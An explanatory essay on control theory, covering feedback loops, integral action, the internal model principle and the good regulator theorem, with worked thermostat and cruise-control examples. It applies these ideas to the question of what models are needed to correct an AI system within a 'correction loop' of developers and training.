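# Plant Models and Reference Models: What a Feedback Regulator Must Contain, and What Correcting an AI Requires

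## The parts of a feedback loop, and where the AI and human values fit in it

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics concerned with steering a system towards wanted behaviour, such as keeping an aircraft on its glide path or a room at a set temperature. Its central device is feedback, in which a sensor measures what the system is doing and sends the measurement to the part that decides how to act on the system next. Since the 1970s control theorists have also asked what the deciding part must contain for the steering to work. Two results from that decade are now used in biology, cognitive science and the study of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The results concern models of different things, though people often summarise both as "a good controller contains a model". Explaining the difference requires names for the parts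 of a feedback loop.

### A heater and a changing target

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini, starts with the example of a gas furnace controlled by a thermostat. It is 50°F outside. The thermostat keeps the house at about 55°F overnight, and its setting rises to 65°F at 6 a.m. The furnace turns on, heats the room to slightly above the new setting and shuts off. After that, the temperature cycles around 65°F.

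The plant is the system being controlled, here the furnace and the house together. The controller, here the thermostat, acts on the plant. "Regulator" is another word for controller, although some textbooks use it only for systems that hold an output steady. The reference is the signal the output should follow, which is 55 degrees until 6 a.m. and 65 after. A reference that never changes is called a set point. Heat leaking through the walls is a disturbance, an outside influence that pushes the output away from the reference. The error is the reference minus the output. It jumps by ten degrees at 6 a.m. because the reference changes while the room's temperature stays the same.

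Another, less familiar part is the exosystem, which *Regulation without calibration* (Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues, 2025) defines as the outside system that generates both the references and the disturbances. For the house, it consists of the family's daily routine and the weather. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, compares the exosystem to an orchestra, with controller and plant as "an attentive but passive audience". This comparison assumes that the loop responds to the exosystem without changing it, which is safe enough to assume for the weather but much less obviously safe for what people want.

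Bin, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, write the whole arrangement in three lines, where a dot means "rate of change of":

- exosystem: ẇ = s(w)
- plant: ẋ = f(w, x, u), with error e = hₑ(w, x) and measurement y = h(w, x)
- controller: ẋ_c = f_c(x_c, y), with control signal u = h_c(x_c, y)

The letter w stands for everything that comes from outside, both references and disturbances, and for any unknown constants in the plant. The state of the plant is x, and the controller's internal state is x_c. The controller succeeds if x stays bounded and e goes to zero over time for every signal the exosystem can produce. Its only input is y, and it never receives w or x directly. Any information it has about the plant or the exosystem, including any model of them, must therefore be built into the functions f_c and h_c from the start or accumulate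 in x_c as measurements come in.

The measurement y can also be misleading, and a controller can act only on the error as measured. The Pearson chapter mentions a thermostat in a living room with a fire burning, where the sensor registers no error while a person in the study is cold. It also repeats a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300°. The supervisor found him holding the thermometer under a cold tap.

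### Open-loop and closed-loop control

A controller that ignores the output and simply issues commands is an open-loop controller. One that measures the output and uses the measurement is a closed-loop, or feedback, controller. The textbook compares the two on a car's cruise control. On the flat, one degree of throttle is worth 10 mph, and each 1% of uphill grade costs 5 mph, so the plant is

y = 10(u − 0.5w),

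with y the speed, u the throttle angle and w the grade. The open-loop controller divides the wanted speed r by ten and sets the throttle there: u = r/10. The speed comes out as r − 5w. At a reference of 65 mph the car does exactly 65 on the flat and 60 on a 1% hill, and it stays at 60, since nothing in the controller registers the shortfall.

The closed-loop controller sets u = 10(r − y), ten times the error. Solving the two equations together gives

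y = (100/101)r − (5/101)w.

The same hill now slows the car by about 0.05 mph. The tradeoff is a small standing error on flat road, about 0.64 mph at 65, because this controller presses the throttle only when there is some error.

The number 1/10 in the open-loop controller is a plant model, about as small as one can be. If the engine weakens so that a degree of throttle yields only 9 mph, the open-loop car drops to 58.5 mph, while the closed-loop car loses only a further 0.07 mph. Here feedback largely replaces accurate knowledge of the plant. But turning up the gain far enough makes many loops unstable; the textbook's example is the squeal of a public-address system. A controller that can look ahead also has an advantage over one that cannot. The Pearson chapter likens pure feedback to driving in thick fog, and describes power stations that feed the known daily cycle of electricity demand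 forward to the boiler before the demand arrives.

A model often helps, but it is harder to say which of these parts, if any, the controller *must* represent inside itself. One main candidate is a plant model, which represents how the plant responds to being acted on, such as how fast the house warms when the furnace is lit. The other is a reference model, which can generate the signal to be followed, such as a temperature schedule of 55 at night and 65 from six. The good regulator theorem (Conant and Ashby, 1970) calls for a model of the system being regulated, while the internal model principle calls for a copy of the exosystem's dynamics.

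### Three senses of "contain a model"

Even once we have settled what is being modeled, "contain a model" can mean at least three things, some much stricter than others.

The weakest is interpretive, meaning that an outside observer can read a model into the controller. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) considers a controller, its environment, and a "good set" of joint states in which the two should remain, such as those where a room is between 19 and 25°C. The observer labels each internal state of the controller with a set of environment states, which are the ones the controller "believes" possible. The labelling is consistent if, after any action and sensor reading, the set attached to the controller's next state includes every environment state that someone reasoning from the old set could not yet rule out. Virgo and colleagues prove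 that a controller can keep the joint system in the good set, from suitable starting states, exactly when a consistent labelling exists under which the controller always "believes" that the joint state is in the good set.

The theorem needs almost no assumptions, but its conclusion is correspondingly weak. Even a doorstop has a model in the theorem's sense, because the observer can label its one internal state with a single set and never revise it. Virgo and colleagues place a detective at the other extreme. The detective's internal states change with every clue, so the labels track real knowledge of the case. In either example, an observer who attributed a different goal to the same system could also attribute different beliefs to it.

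A stronger sense is mirroring: the controller's states move in step with the states of the thing modelled. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, define a model as a map μ from the states of one system onto the states of another that preserves the dynamics. For systems without inputs the condition is

μ(next(x)) = next(μ(x)).

The second system mirrors the first if letting the first take a step and then translating its state gives the same result as translating first and then letting the second take a step. The map that does the translating may discard detail. For example, a switch that flips between "odd" and "even" each hour coarsely mirrors a clock that counts the 24 hours of the day. A switch that shows "morning" or "afternoon" does not, because the hour after a "morning" hour may be either, so the switch's current state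 doesn't determine its next one. Baltieri and colleagues also show that, for systems without inputs, mirroring implies the interpretive sense: whenever one system mirrors another, an observer can consistently interpret it as tracking the other. The interpretive sense itself guarantees little, as the doorstop example shows.

The strongest sense is predictive, meaning the controller computes what will happen and acts on the result. Bin and colleagues review evidence that nervous systems do this with what neuroscientists call forward models. A forward model takes a copy of the motor command and computes the sensation the command should produce, so the brain can act on that prediction before slow nerves deliver the actual sensation. In one experiment they describe, Mehta and Schaal found that people could keep a virtual inverted pendulum balanced when the display went blank for 500 milliseconds,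 which is hard to explain if they were only reacting to what they saw. Because forward models are plant models, Bin and colleagues place them outside the internal model principle. They leave open how far nervous systems represent such models explicitly or compute them implicitly.

Prediction implies mirroring less strictly than mirroring implies interpretation. A perfect predictor would have to mirror what it predicts, but real predictors are approximate, so they mirror it only approximately. The senses are ordered by how much each requires.

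Thermostats come in all three kinds. A plain one has two states, on and off, and an observer can interpret "on" as "the room is not yet too warm". One with a 24-hour timer has a part that mirrors the household's routine. One that lit the furnace at 5:20 because it had calculated that the house takes forty minutes to warm by ten degrees would be using predictions about the house. The timer is a model of the reference and the forty-minute estimate is a model of the plant, so a claim that a controller "needs a model" is incomplete unless it specifies what is modeled and in what sense.

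### Two loops in alignment

Alignment involves two feedback loops, and the AI plays a different part in each. In the correction loop, people measure the AI's behaviour and change the AI. In the action loop, the AI acts on the world to serve what people want.

| | Plant | Controller | Reference | "The regulator needs a model of values" then means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction loop | The AI | Developers, training and evaluations | Human values | The people and tools that train and test the AI must contain a model of values |
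| Action loop | The world | The AI | Human values | The AI must contain a model of values |

The last column can cause confusion because the sentence means different things in the two loops. In the action loop it is a claim about the inside of the AI, while in the correction loop it is about the developers and their apparatus, and could be true even if the AI contained nothing of the kind. The meaning of "the regulator needs a model of the plant" also changes, because the plant is the world in the action loop and the AI in the correction loop.

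A thermostat is also part of both loops. In the action loop, it heats the room. If the family finds the house cold at breakfast and someone reprograms the thermostat, that person is the controller of a correction loop and the thermostat is part of the plant. The Pearson chapter notes that newer thermostats use motion detectors to learn what temperatures a household wants over the day. Such a thermostat has a learned reference model inside the action loop, and the family may still have to correct it.

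Language model training is a concrete example of the correction loop. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, as a control loop. Developers first train a language model on text, then train a reward model on people's judgements of outputs, and then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. In the paper's account, the language model is the system, human feedback is the signal and reinforcement learning is the controller. The reward model is hard to place because it is a sensor, in that it scores behaviour, but also a rough model of what people prefer, learned from their judgements.

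The question of what correcting an AI requires is about the correction loop. The action loop is relevant where an argument depends on it. This is sometimes unavoidable because the two loops are nested, since the plant that developers are trying to correct, the AI, is itself a controller with its own loop.

These roles are a modelling choice. Wonham says his theory doesn't need a sharp distinction between controller and plant, and he keeps the distinction for intuition and tradition. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) assigns the roles differently from Nosrati and colleagues. It treats a neural network as a control system in which the layers correspond to time and the weights are the control signal, so training becomes the design of an open-loop controller.

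Human values also change. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, likens their evolution in new environments to the unpredictable disturbances of control theory. Beren Millidge's *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* describes defining a target and measuring deviations from it during recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems.

Control theory allows both descriptions. Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* notes that external signals can count as disturbances to reject or as signals to track, depending on the application. This is possible because raising the target temperature by five degrees changes the error by the same amount as cooling the room by five degrees, and a controller that receives only the error cannot tell which happened. In the correction loop, a change in people's values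 disturbs the match between the AI and what people want. The controller rejects this disturbance by changing the AI to restore the match, not by holding the AI to people's earlier values.

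## Why exact tracking requires a model of the signal

A controller that receives only the error gets no information once the error reaches zero, but it usually must keep acting. A house at 65°F on a cold day loses heat continuously, so it needs heat even when the thermostat registers no error. If the target temperature follows a daily schedule, the heating must follow that schedule too. Because no outside signal prompts this action, something inside the loop must generate it.

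The internal model principle states this observation as a theorem. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved it for linear systems, in which the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each. They called a regulator structurally stable if it stays stable and keeps the error at zero even after small changes in the system's parameters. They showed that every regulator with this property uses feedback of the regulated variable and contains, inside the feedback loop, a "suitably reduplicated model" of the dynamics behind the references and disturbances. "Reduplicated" means that the controller needs a separate copy of the model for each output it regulates. Francis and Wonham (1976) extended the result to weakly nonlinear plants with step changes in the reference or the disturbance.

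For linear systems, a copy of the exosystem is also enough if another component stabilises the loop. Bin and colleagues credit the standard design to Davison, another control theorist of the 1970s. This design feeds the error into the copy and adds a stabilising component.

### The single-input case

For a plant with one input and one output, the proof takes a few lines of algebra. Engineers write each part of a linear loop as a transfer function, a ratio of polynomials in a variable s. Multiplying by s stands for taking the rate of change, and dividing by s stands for adding up over time. Passing a signal through a component then becomes multiplication. With plant P, controller C, reference r and error e, the output is PCe, so e = r − PCe, and therefore

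e = r / (1 + PC).

For a constant reference, setting s = 0 in P and C gives the long-run error. If the plant doubles a steady input and the controller outputs half the error, then PC = 1 and half the reference remains as error. A larger gain shrinks the error, but only an infinite PC at s = 0 removes it, which requires a factor of 1/s in the plant or the controller. A component with this factor is an integrator, which adds up its input over time. Boyd's lecture notes *Integral action* introduce integral control as the extreme case of a controller with infinite gain for constant signals.

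Other signals work similarly. Żak (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle*, writes the plant as Np/Dp, the controller as Nc/Dc and the reference as Nr/Dr, where every N and D is a polynomial. The formula becomes

e = [DpDc / (DpDc + NpNc)] × [Nr/Dr].

The roots of the denominators determine how the error e changes over time. A root with a negative real part contributes a term that dies out, and any other root contributes a term that persists. For a persistent reference, such as a constant or a steady oscillation, every root of Dr contributes a persistent term. By Żak's theorem, the error vanishes if and only if the loop is stable (all the roots of DpDc + NpNc have negative real parts) and DpDc contains Dr as a factor, which cancels the persistent terms. Dr is also the polynomial form of the differential equation that the reference obeys, so the loop must contain a component that could generate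 the reference by itself.

| Signal | Law in continuous time | Dr | Law in discrete steps | What the generator stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | ṙ = 0 | s | r(t+1) = r(t) | One number: the level |
| Ramp | r̈ = 0 | s² | r(t+2) = 2r(t+1) − r(t) | Two numbers: level and slope |
| Sinusoid of frequency ω | r̈ = −ω²r | s² + ω² | r(t+2) = 2cos(ω)r(t+1) − r(t) | Two numbers: value and rate of change |

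The condition concerns the product DpDc, so the generator may be part of the plant. In Boyd's example, the controller applies a force to a mass. Force accumulates into velocity and velocity into position, so the plant contains two integrators. A controller without integrators can therefore hold the mass at a constant position.

But this depends on the plant staying as it is, and a spring attached to the mass would remove both integrators. A much smaller change can have the same effect. Consider a plant that carries its whole output over from one step to the next, y(t+1) = y(t) + u(t). With the rule u = 0.5e, it reaches a target of 10 exactly. If it carries over only 99%, the error settles at about 0.2, because the cancellation is no longer exact. A designer who cannot rely on the plant's parameters must therefore put the generator in the controller, whose contents the designer chooses. Francis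 and Wonham's requirement of structural stability forces the designer to do this.

### A worked example

Take a plant that loses half its output at every step and gains b times the control signal:

y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + b·u(t).

If the target is 10 and b = 1, holding the output at 10 takes u = 5 at every step to replace what leaks away.

A proportional controller sets u = 0.5e. Substituting e = 10 − y gives y(t+1) = 0.5y + 5 − 0.5y = 5, so the output goes to 5 and stays there, with an error of 5. Like the closed-loop cruise control, this controller acts only when there is an error. With a gain of k, the remaining error is 5/(0.5 + k). The loop becomes unstable once k reaches 1.5, so any stable proportional controller leaves an error greater than 2.5 on this plant.

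One could add the missing amount by hand and set u = 5 + 0.5e. The output then settles at exactly 10 without an integrator. But the 5 is correct only for this plant and target. If b falls to 0.8, the output settles at about 8.9. If the target moves to 12 instead, the output settles at 11.

Integral action finds the missing amount from the error:

u(t+1) = u(t) + 0.2e(t).

Here u stops changing only when the error is zero. Starting from y = u = 0, the output goes 0, 0, 2, 5, 8.1, 10.65, overshoots to about 13 at the seventh step, and then settles at 10 with u = 5. For another value of b, u settles at 5/b and the error still goes to zero, as long as the loop is stable. Deviations from the settled state grow or shrink according to the roots of

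λ² − 1.5λ + 0.5 + 0.2b = 0,

and these roots all lie inside the unit circle, which means that deviations shrink, exactly when b is between 0 and 2.5. Within that range the controller needs no estimate of b. Boyd states the general fact that under integral action the loop's steady response doesn't depend on the plant's steady gain at all while the loop remains stable. Outside the range the controller still contains its integrator, but the output diverges, so the designer needs at least enough knowledge of the plant to secure stability.

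Now let the target rise by 1 at every step. To keep pace, the output must also rise by 1 per step. Since b·u(t) = y(t+1) − 0.5y(t), the control signal must then rise by 0.5/b per step. But u rises by 0.2e per step, so the loop settles where 0.2e = 0.5/b, that is, where

e = 2.5/b.

With b = 1, the output lags 2.5 behind the target forever. The controller needs that error to keep u rising, much as the proportional controller needed one to keep u above zero.

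A second running total removes the lag:

v(t+1) = v(t) + e(t)
u(t+1) = u(t) + 0.2e(t) + 0.02v(t).

When the error is zero, v stays constant and u keeps rising by 0.02v per step, as a ramp requires. The value of v settles at 25/b. This loop is stable for b between 0 and about 2.16, a slightly narrower range than before. Without the term 0.2e(t), the loop does not settle, whatever weight v gets. Żak's handout contains the same two outcomes for a different plant. A single integrator leaves a constant error of 2 on a ramp, and a double integrator alone makes the error diverge.

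### What the controller copies

The integral controller contains the law u(t+1) = u(t), which holds whenever the error is zero. It does not contain the number 5 or 10, because the level comes from past errors, and the same controller would have reached a different level if the target or b had been different. With two integrators, the rule that slopes stay constant is built in, but past errors determine the slope of the ramp, which is stored in v. For a sinusoid, the frequency is built in, and past errors determine the amplitude and phase.

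To hold the error at zero, the controller generates the necessary control signal rather than the reference itself. In the worked example, the control signal is the constant 5/b and the reference is the constant 10. For a linear plant the two signals obey the same law, so people can speak loosely of a model of the reference. If the plant is nonlinear, the signals may obey different laws.

Wonham illustrates the difference between a law and its particular solutions with Mark Twain, who learned from a Mississippi pilot to steer by the shape of the river in his head. The river wanders, but the shape is supposed to be fixed. Wonham reconciles the two by arguing that a small perturbation only moves the exosystem onto a neighbouring trajectory of the same dynamics, and any of those trajectories can serve as "the shape".

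Learning the level from errors doesn't help much if the law is wrong. Suppose the target in the worked example swings up and down once every 24 steps, and b = 1. The integral controller leaves an error that swings 86% as much as the target. A suitably stabilised controller with an oscillator at the target's frequency would bring the error to zero, but one with an oscillator tuned to another frequency would not. Bin and colleagues note that the classical linear regulators cannot handle an uncertain exosystem. Researchers have worked on adaptive versions for that case since the mid-1990s.

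### Wonham's version for sets and functions

Transfer functions work only for linear systems, and Wonham wanted to know how much of the principle depends on them. He splits it into two assertions:

- If a controller works by error feedback and regulates perfectly, it contains an internal model.
- If a system regulates perfectly and goes on doing so when its parameters change, it has both error feedback and an internal model.

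He proves the claim about error feedback using only sets and functions. The exosystem, controller and plant have a joint state. One function maps each joint state to the next, and another extracts the controller's part of a joint state. The target set K contains every joint state in which the error is zero.

The theorem has four conditions. Internal stability means that, from any starting point, the joint system ends up in a set of states that match the exosystem's states one for one, so the exosystem eventually determines everything else. Perfect regulation means this final set lies inside K. Error feedback means that, while the joint state is in K, the controller's next state depends only on its current state. Detectability means that, if the joint system starts in the final set, an observer who watches only the controller's states over time can work out the exosystem's starting state.

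Wonham's note omits the proof, but *The internal model principle*, a post on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, explains it in plain language. The proof takes a controller state w and any joint state in K that contains it. Advancing that joint state by one step gives a new controller state. Error feedback guarantees that this new state is the same for every such joint state, so the procedure defines a rule for updating the controller from its own state alone. On the final set, this rule keeps the controller in step with the exosystem.

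The copy loses no information about the exosystem's state, because each exosystem state has its own controller state. If two different exosystem states corresponded to the same controller state, the controller would pass through the same sequence of states from then on in both cases, and detectability rules this out.

This last step implies that the controller must have at least as many states as the part of the exosystem that it can detect. Suppose a heating schedule repeats every 24 hours and changes on the hour. A controller that receives only the error and tracks the schedule exactly needs at least 24 states, or 168 if the weekend schedule is different. For linear systems, the bound applies to the number of stored variables. Sontag proves that some of the internal model's variables, in suitable coordinates, obey the exosystem's equation whenever the error is zero. A constant signal therefore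 requires one variable, a sinusoid two, and a constant plus daily and weekly sinusoids five.

Each condition excludes a different way of tracking well without a model. If regulation did not have to be perfect, the proportional controller from the worked example would count as tracking well without a model. It has no memory, and its error of 5 keeps the system from ever entering K, so the proof cannot start.

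A controller that isn't limited to error feedback could measure the reference r directly and set u = r/(2b). On the worked plant, this brings the error to zero for any constant r, provided the controller has the exact value of b. The controller stores nothing about the reference because it can always measure it. Under error feedback, as the Alignment Forum post explains, the error is the controller's only input, so when the error is zero, the controller has nothing else to respond to.

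If internal stability fails, the controller and plant might sustain a motion of their own that never appears in the error. The controller's state would then depend partly on how the loop started, not only on the exosystem's state.

Without detectability, the controller's state still evolves in step with the exosystem's, but its copy of the exosystem may be incomplete. For instance, if rain doesn't affect a house's temperature, the thermostat's states need not distinguish wet days from dry ones. Wonham handles this by merging exosystem states that the controller cannot distinguish and applying the theorem to the result. The Alignment Forum post notes that in some systems this merging continues until only one state remains, so the controller "models" the exosystem only in a trivial sense. How much the theorem guarantees therefore depends on how much of the exosystem affects the controller.

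The claim about robustness needs a further assumption, which Wonham calls rich parameter perturbation. For any given state of the exosystem, changes in the parameters must be able to move the exosystem's and the plant's parts of the joint state through all their possible values, and regulation must survive every such change. Wonham derives that, on the final set, the controller's next state then cannot depend on the parts that the perturbations vary, so it depends only on the controller's own state. This is the error-feedback condition, which Wonham here derives instead of assuming.

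### Sontag's condition and the bacterium

A system whose output is always zero regulates perfectly and contains no model of anything. Sontag uses this example to show that perfect regulation implies an internal model only under some further condition. Francis and Wonham's condition is robustness to changes in the plant. This condition is awkward to apply to a living cell, because nobody can say which molecules are the controller and which are the plant.

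Sontag's alternative is signal detection, which requires the output to reflect sudden changes in the input before returning to its resting value. Formally, some derivative of the output must depend directly on the current input, with a coefficient that is never zero. For a linear system, this only requires that the input has some effect on the output. Sontag remarks that an engineer would often want the opposite. Ideally, passengers in a car never feel a bump in the road, whereas a cell often needs to register a change in its surroundings before it settles again.

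His proof for linear systems uses the zeros of a transfer function. Let the system from input u to output y be p/q, where p and q are polynomials. Dividing q by p gives q = ap + b, with b the remainder, and the equation qy = pu becomes

ay = u − (b/p)y.

The same system can be redrawn as a feedback loop in which a component b/p receives the system's output and feeds back into the system. If the output goes to zero for every signal an exosystem can generate, then p must contain the exosystem's polynomial as a factor, since nothing else could cancel the persistent terms. That polynomial is then in the denominator of b/p, so b/p includes a generator of those signals, and the generator's only input is the system's output. Sontag reaches the same conclusion for nonlinear systems under two additional technical assumptions, provided that the exosystem keeps returning close to its earlier states.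 Constants and sinusoids meet this requirement, but ramps don't, as Bin and colleagues point out, so the nonlinear theorem doesn't cover ramps.

The redrawing can uncover integrators that nobody would find by looking at the original equations. Bin and colleagues give a common type of biochemical circuit as an example. An input u promotes both an intermediate substance x and an output y, while x holds y back:

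ẋ = αu − δx
ẏ = βu/x − γy.

For any constant input, y settles at βδ/(αγ), a level that doesn't depend on u. The equations contain no obvious feedback from y. But the combination z = αy − β log x satisfies

ż = βδ − αγy,

which is zero exactly when y is at its resting level. So z adds up the error, although no single substance in the circuit does.

The standard biological case of integral action is bacterial chemotaxis, the movement of bacteria towards higher concentrations of an attractant such as a nutrient. In *Escherichia coli* the regulated quantity is the activity of a kinase, an enzyme that passes signals to other proteins. A sudden change in the attractant's concentration alters this activity. If the concentration then stays constant, the activity returns to its resting value and the bacterium moves at random again. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback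 regulations of protein level* credits Yi and colleagues with showing that this adaptation results from integral feedback. According to Bin and colleagues, the memory is receptor methylation, the small chemical tags that the cell adds to its receptors and removes. In the model that Sontag analyses, the total concentration of receptors acts as the integrator, since its rate of change equals the error.

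In the theorem's sense, this bacterium has a model of the equation u̇ = 0, the law that concentrations stay constant. It has no map of where the food is. Even this description assumes that the loop does not affect its input, but a swimming bacterium does affect its input, because the concentrations it meets depend on where it turns. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, point out that this effect can keep its sensors operating away from the resting state.

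### The principle in Bayesian terms

Cognitive scientists who say that the brain contains a model of the world often mean that it holds beliefs about hidden states and revises them in a Bayesian way as evidence comes in. Baltieri and colleagues asked whether the internal model principle yields a model in that sense. They used Bayesian filtering, in which a reasoner updates its belief to reflect how it expects the hidden state to change, then corrects that belief after each observation. A belief here is again a set of possible states, without probabilities.

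Under the theorem's assumptions, the controller mirrors the exosystem when tracking is exact, so the link Baltieri and colleagues proved between mirroring and consistent interpretation applies. The belief attached to each controller state is the set of exosystem states that can occur with it.

Baltieri and colleagues stress that the resulting filtering is very limited. Under error feedback, a controller that is on target runs by itself, so no observation ever changes a belief. The beliefs also never overlap, so each state of the world belongs to exactly one of them. A detective's beliefs often overlap, since a suspect who remains possible after one clue may also remain possible after a different one. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the control theorists' definition of a model is too narrow for a general account of Bayesian modelling. The hidden world also need not be real. Wonham once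 called the exosystem a "convenient fiction" for specifying which signals a controller should handle, and the Bayesian reading requires only that the beliefs be consistent.

Rebuilding the theorem also led them to question two of its assumptions. One is that the final joint states match the exosystem's states one-for-one, which they find strong and hard to motivate. Without this assumption, the controller still models the whole joint system of exosystem, plant and controller. They regard this as the stronger theorem because it assumes less. It is also further from the usual reading of the principle, that the controller models the outside world.

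Their other doubt is about error feedback, meaning a controller that runs by itself while on target. This fails when there is noise and the target includes a margin, such as keeping a room within a degree of 65°F, because the controller must respond to the noise to keep the temperature inside the margin. Similarly, an ordinary thermostat that lets the room cycle around its setting switches in response to the measured temperature even while the room is warm enough. The proof doesn't apply to such a thermostat, which can do its job without a model of the weather.

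### Approximate tracking

The principle applies only when the error must go to exactly zero. A controller that keeps the error acceptably small may contain no generator for the signal it follows. The closed-loop cruise control, for instance, has no integrator and no model of the road.

The error from a missing generator depends on how fast the signal changes. In the worked example, the lag is 2.5/b when the target rises by 1 per step. When the target rises by 0.01 per step, the lag is 0.025/b, which many users would never notice. The error on a cycle falls from 86% of the swing when the cycle takes 24 steps to about 9% when it takes 168. Raising the integral gain also reduces the ramp lag, but on this plant the lag must stay above 1 for the loop to be stable when the target rises by 1 per step. Tuning therefore cannot replace the second integrator where the lag has to be zero.

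*Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation might serve a living cell well enough. If an organism's response returns almost to its old level, that is therefore only weak evidence that the organism contains an exact integrator, because a circuit without one could produce much the same response. For an engineer, the choice between one integrator and two depends on how fast the target moves and how much harm a steady lag would do, which are factors the theorem does not include.

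## What the good regulator theorem says must be modelled

The good regulator theorem is five years older than the internal model principle and was meant to apply more broadly. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) observed that people were modelling systems as varied as New York's air traffic and the hormones of pregnant sheep because they thought a model might help. They wanted to prove that a model is necessary. The designer of an airport's control system could then stop worrying that modelling was a waste of money, and neuroscientists would know that the brain must model its surroundings.

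### The theorem and its proof

The proof uses three sets: S, the states the system can be in; R, the responses open to the regulator; and Z, the outcomes. A function ψ gives the outcome z = ψ(r, s) for each response r and state s, so for finite sets ψ is a table. Each state s has a fixed probability p(s). A regulator is a rule p(r|s) that gives the probability of response r when the system is in state s.

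Success means that the outcomes vary as little as possible. Conant and Ashby measure the variation by Shannon entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

which is zero when one outcome is certain and 1.58 bits when three outcomes are equally likely. They like entropy because it works even for outcomes that have names but no numbers, such as the species of fish in a trawl. The drawback is that it ignores whether an outcome is any good. Conant and Ashby start from a set G of good outcomes but do not use it in the proof. Harwood, in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), repeats an example from another expositor, Daniel Scholten: a thermostat that almost always brings the room to 350°F has an outcome entropy close to zero.

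Suppose that a regulator makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible, but sometimes responds to state s with r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and that these lead to different outcomes. Let r₁ be the response whose outcome is at least as likely overall. If the regulator chose r₁ slightly more often in state s, and r₂ slightly less often, the distribution of outcomes would become more uneven and its entropy would fall. But the entropy was already as low as possible, so r₁ and r₂ must lead to the same outcome.

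If an optimal regulator picks its response at random in some state, the responses it picks among must therefore all have the same outcome. Fixing one of those responses for each state leaves the entropy unchanged and turns the rule into a function h from S to R. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator makes its response a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model because its actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping h". In their abstract they claim an isomorphism, a one-to-one correspondence, but h may send many states to the same response.

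### A house in three kinds of weather

Take a house whose temperature depends on the day's weather and on what the heating system does. The three kinds of weather are equally likely, and the entries are in °F.

| Weather | Heat | Off | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 65 | 55 | 45 |
| Mild | 75 | 65 | 55 |
| Hot | 85 | 75 | 65 |

If the system stays off, the house is at 55, 65 or 75 with equal probability, and the entropy is 1.58 bits. If the regulator heats on cold days, cools on hot days and tosses a coin between "off" and "heat" on mild ones, the house is at 65 with probability 5/6 and at 75 with probability 1/6, and the entropy is 0.65 bits. Always choosing "off" on mild days brings the entropy to zero. No other rule does, because 65 is the only temperature that appears in every row. Under this rule, someone who saw only the responses could work out the weather, so the word "model" has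 some justification here.

Suppose a cut-out stops the cooler from running on mild days, so that "cool" and "off" both give 65 in the middle row. A regulator that chooses between them at random does as well as one that always makes the same choice. Conant and Ashby accept that such random regulators are optimal without being models, but dismiss them as unnecessarily complex. A regulator that chooses "cool" on both mild and hot days does count as a model, although its responses no longer distinguish the two.

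Finally, replace the cooler with a cellar that stays at 65 whatever the weather, and let the outcome be the temperature around the family.

| Weather | Heat | Off | Cellar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 65 | 55 | 65 |
| Mild | 75 | 65 | 65 |
| Hot | 85 | 75 | 65 |

A regulator that always sends the family to the cellar has zero entropy. Its response is a constant function of the weather, so by the theorem's definition it is a model of the weather, even though it contains no information about the weather and doesn't need to observe it. (The rule "heat, off, cellar" also gives 65 every day. Conant and Ashby's idea of simplicity only penalises randomness, so it doesn't rank the two rules, but by any ordinary standard the constant one is simpler.) Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* makes the same point with a golfer on a green that slopes so that every putt goes in.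 The best putter angle can be 63 degrees every time, even though that angle contains no information about where the hole is.

### What S stands for

A control engineer would call the rows of the weather table disturbances. The plant is the house with its heater and cooler. It turns weather and a response into a temperature, so the table itself represents the plant. The theorem makes the response a function of the row, but it doesn't require the regulator to contain any part of the table, which Conant and Ashby say is "presumed given".

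The best h depends on the table. If an electrician crosses the wires so that "heat" cools and "cool" heats, the old rule becomes a bad one. But the regulator can follow a rule without a model of the wiring, as long as the wiring informed the choice of rule, whether by a designer or by natural selection. We can also learn little about the table from the rule. If "heat, off, cool" gives zero entropy, we can infer that three of the nine cells hold the same temperature, but nothing about the other six.

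Conant and Ashby's vocabulary fits this reading less well. They put the primary disturbers, such as snow or mechanical emergencies at the airport, in a separate set, D. S is "the rest of the system", which they also call the reguland and the regulator's opponent. At the airport, S includes the positions of aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks. In their other example, a hunter shooting at a pheasant, S covers the dynamics of bird and gun. The gun looks very much like part of a plant, since the hunter aims it, and a reader could fairly conclude from these definitions alone that the regulator has to model the plant.

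The proof allows only part of this. It keeps p(s) fixed while the regulator's rule varies, so S cannot include anything that the response changes. S can include the aircraft's positions when the control tower issues an instruction, or the hunter's posture as the bird flies up, but not the direction of the gun after he has swung it. In the notation of the feedback loop, S can combine the outside signal w with the plant's current state x, while ψ contains the law by which the plant responds to the control signal u. S therefore covers whatever varies and requires a response, which is broader than what engineers call a "disturbance".

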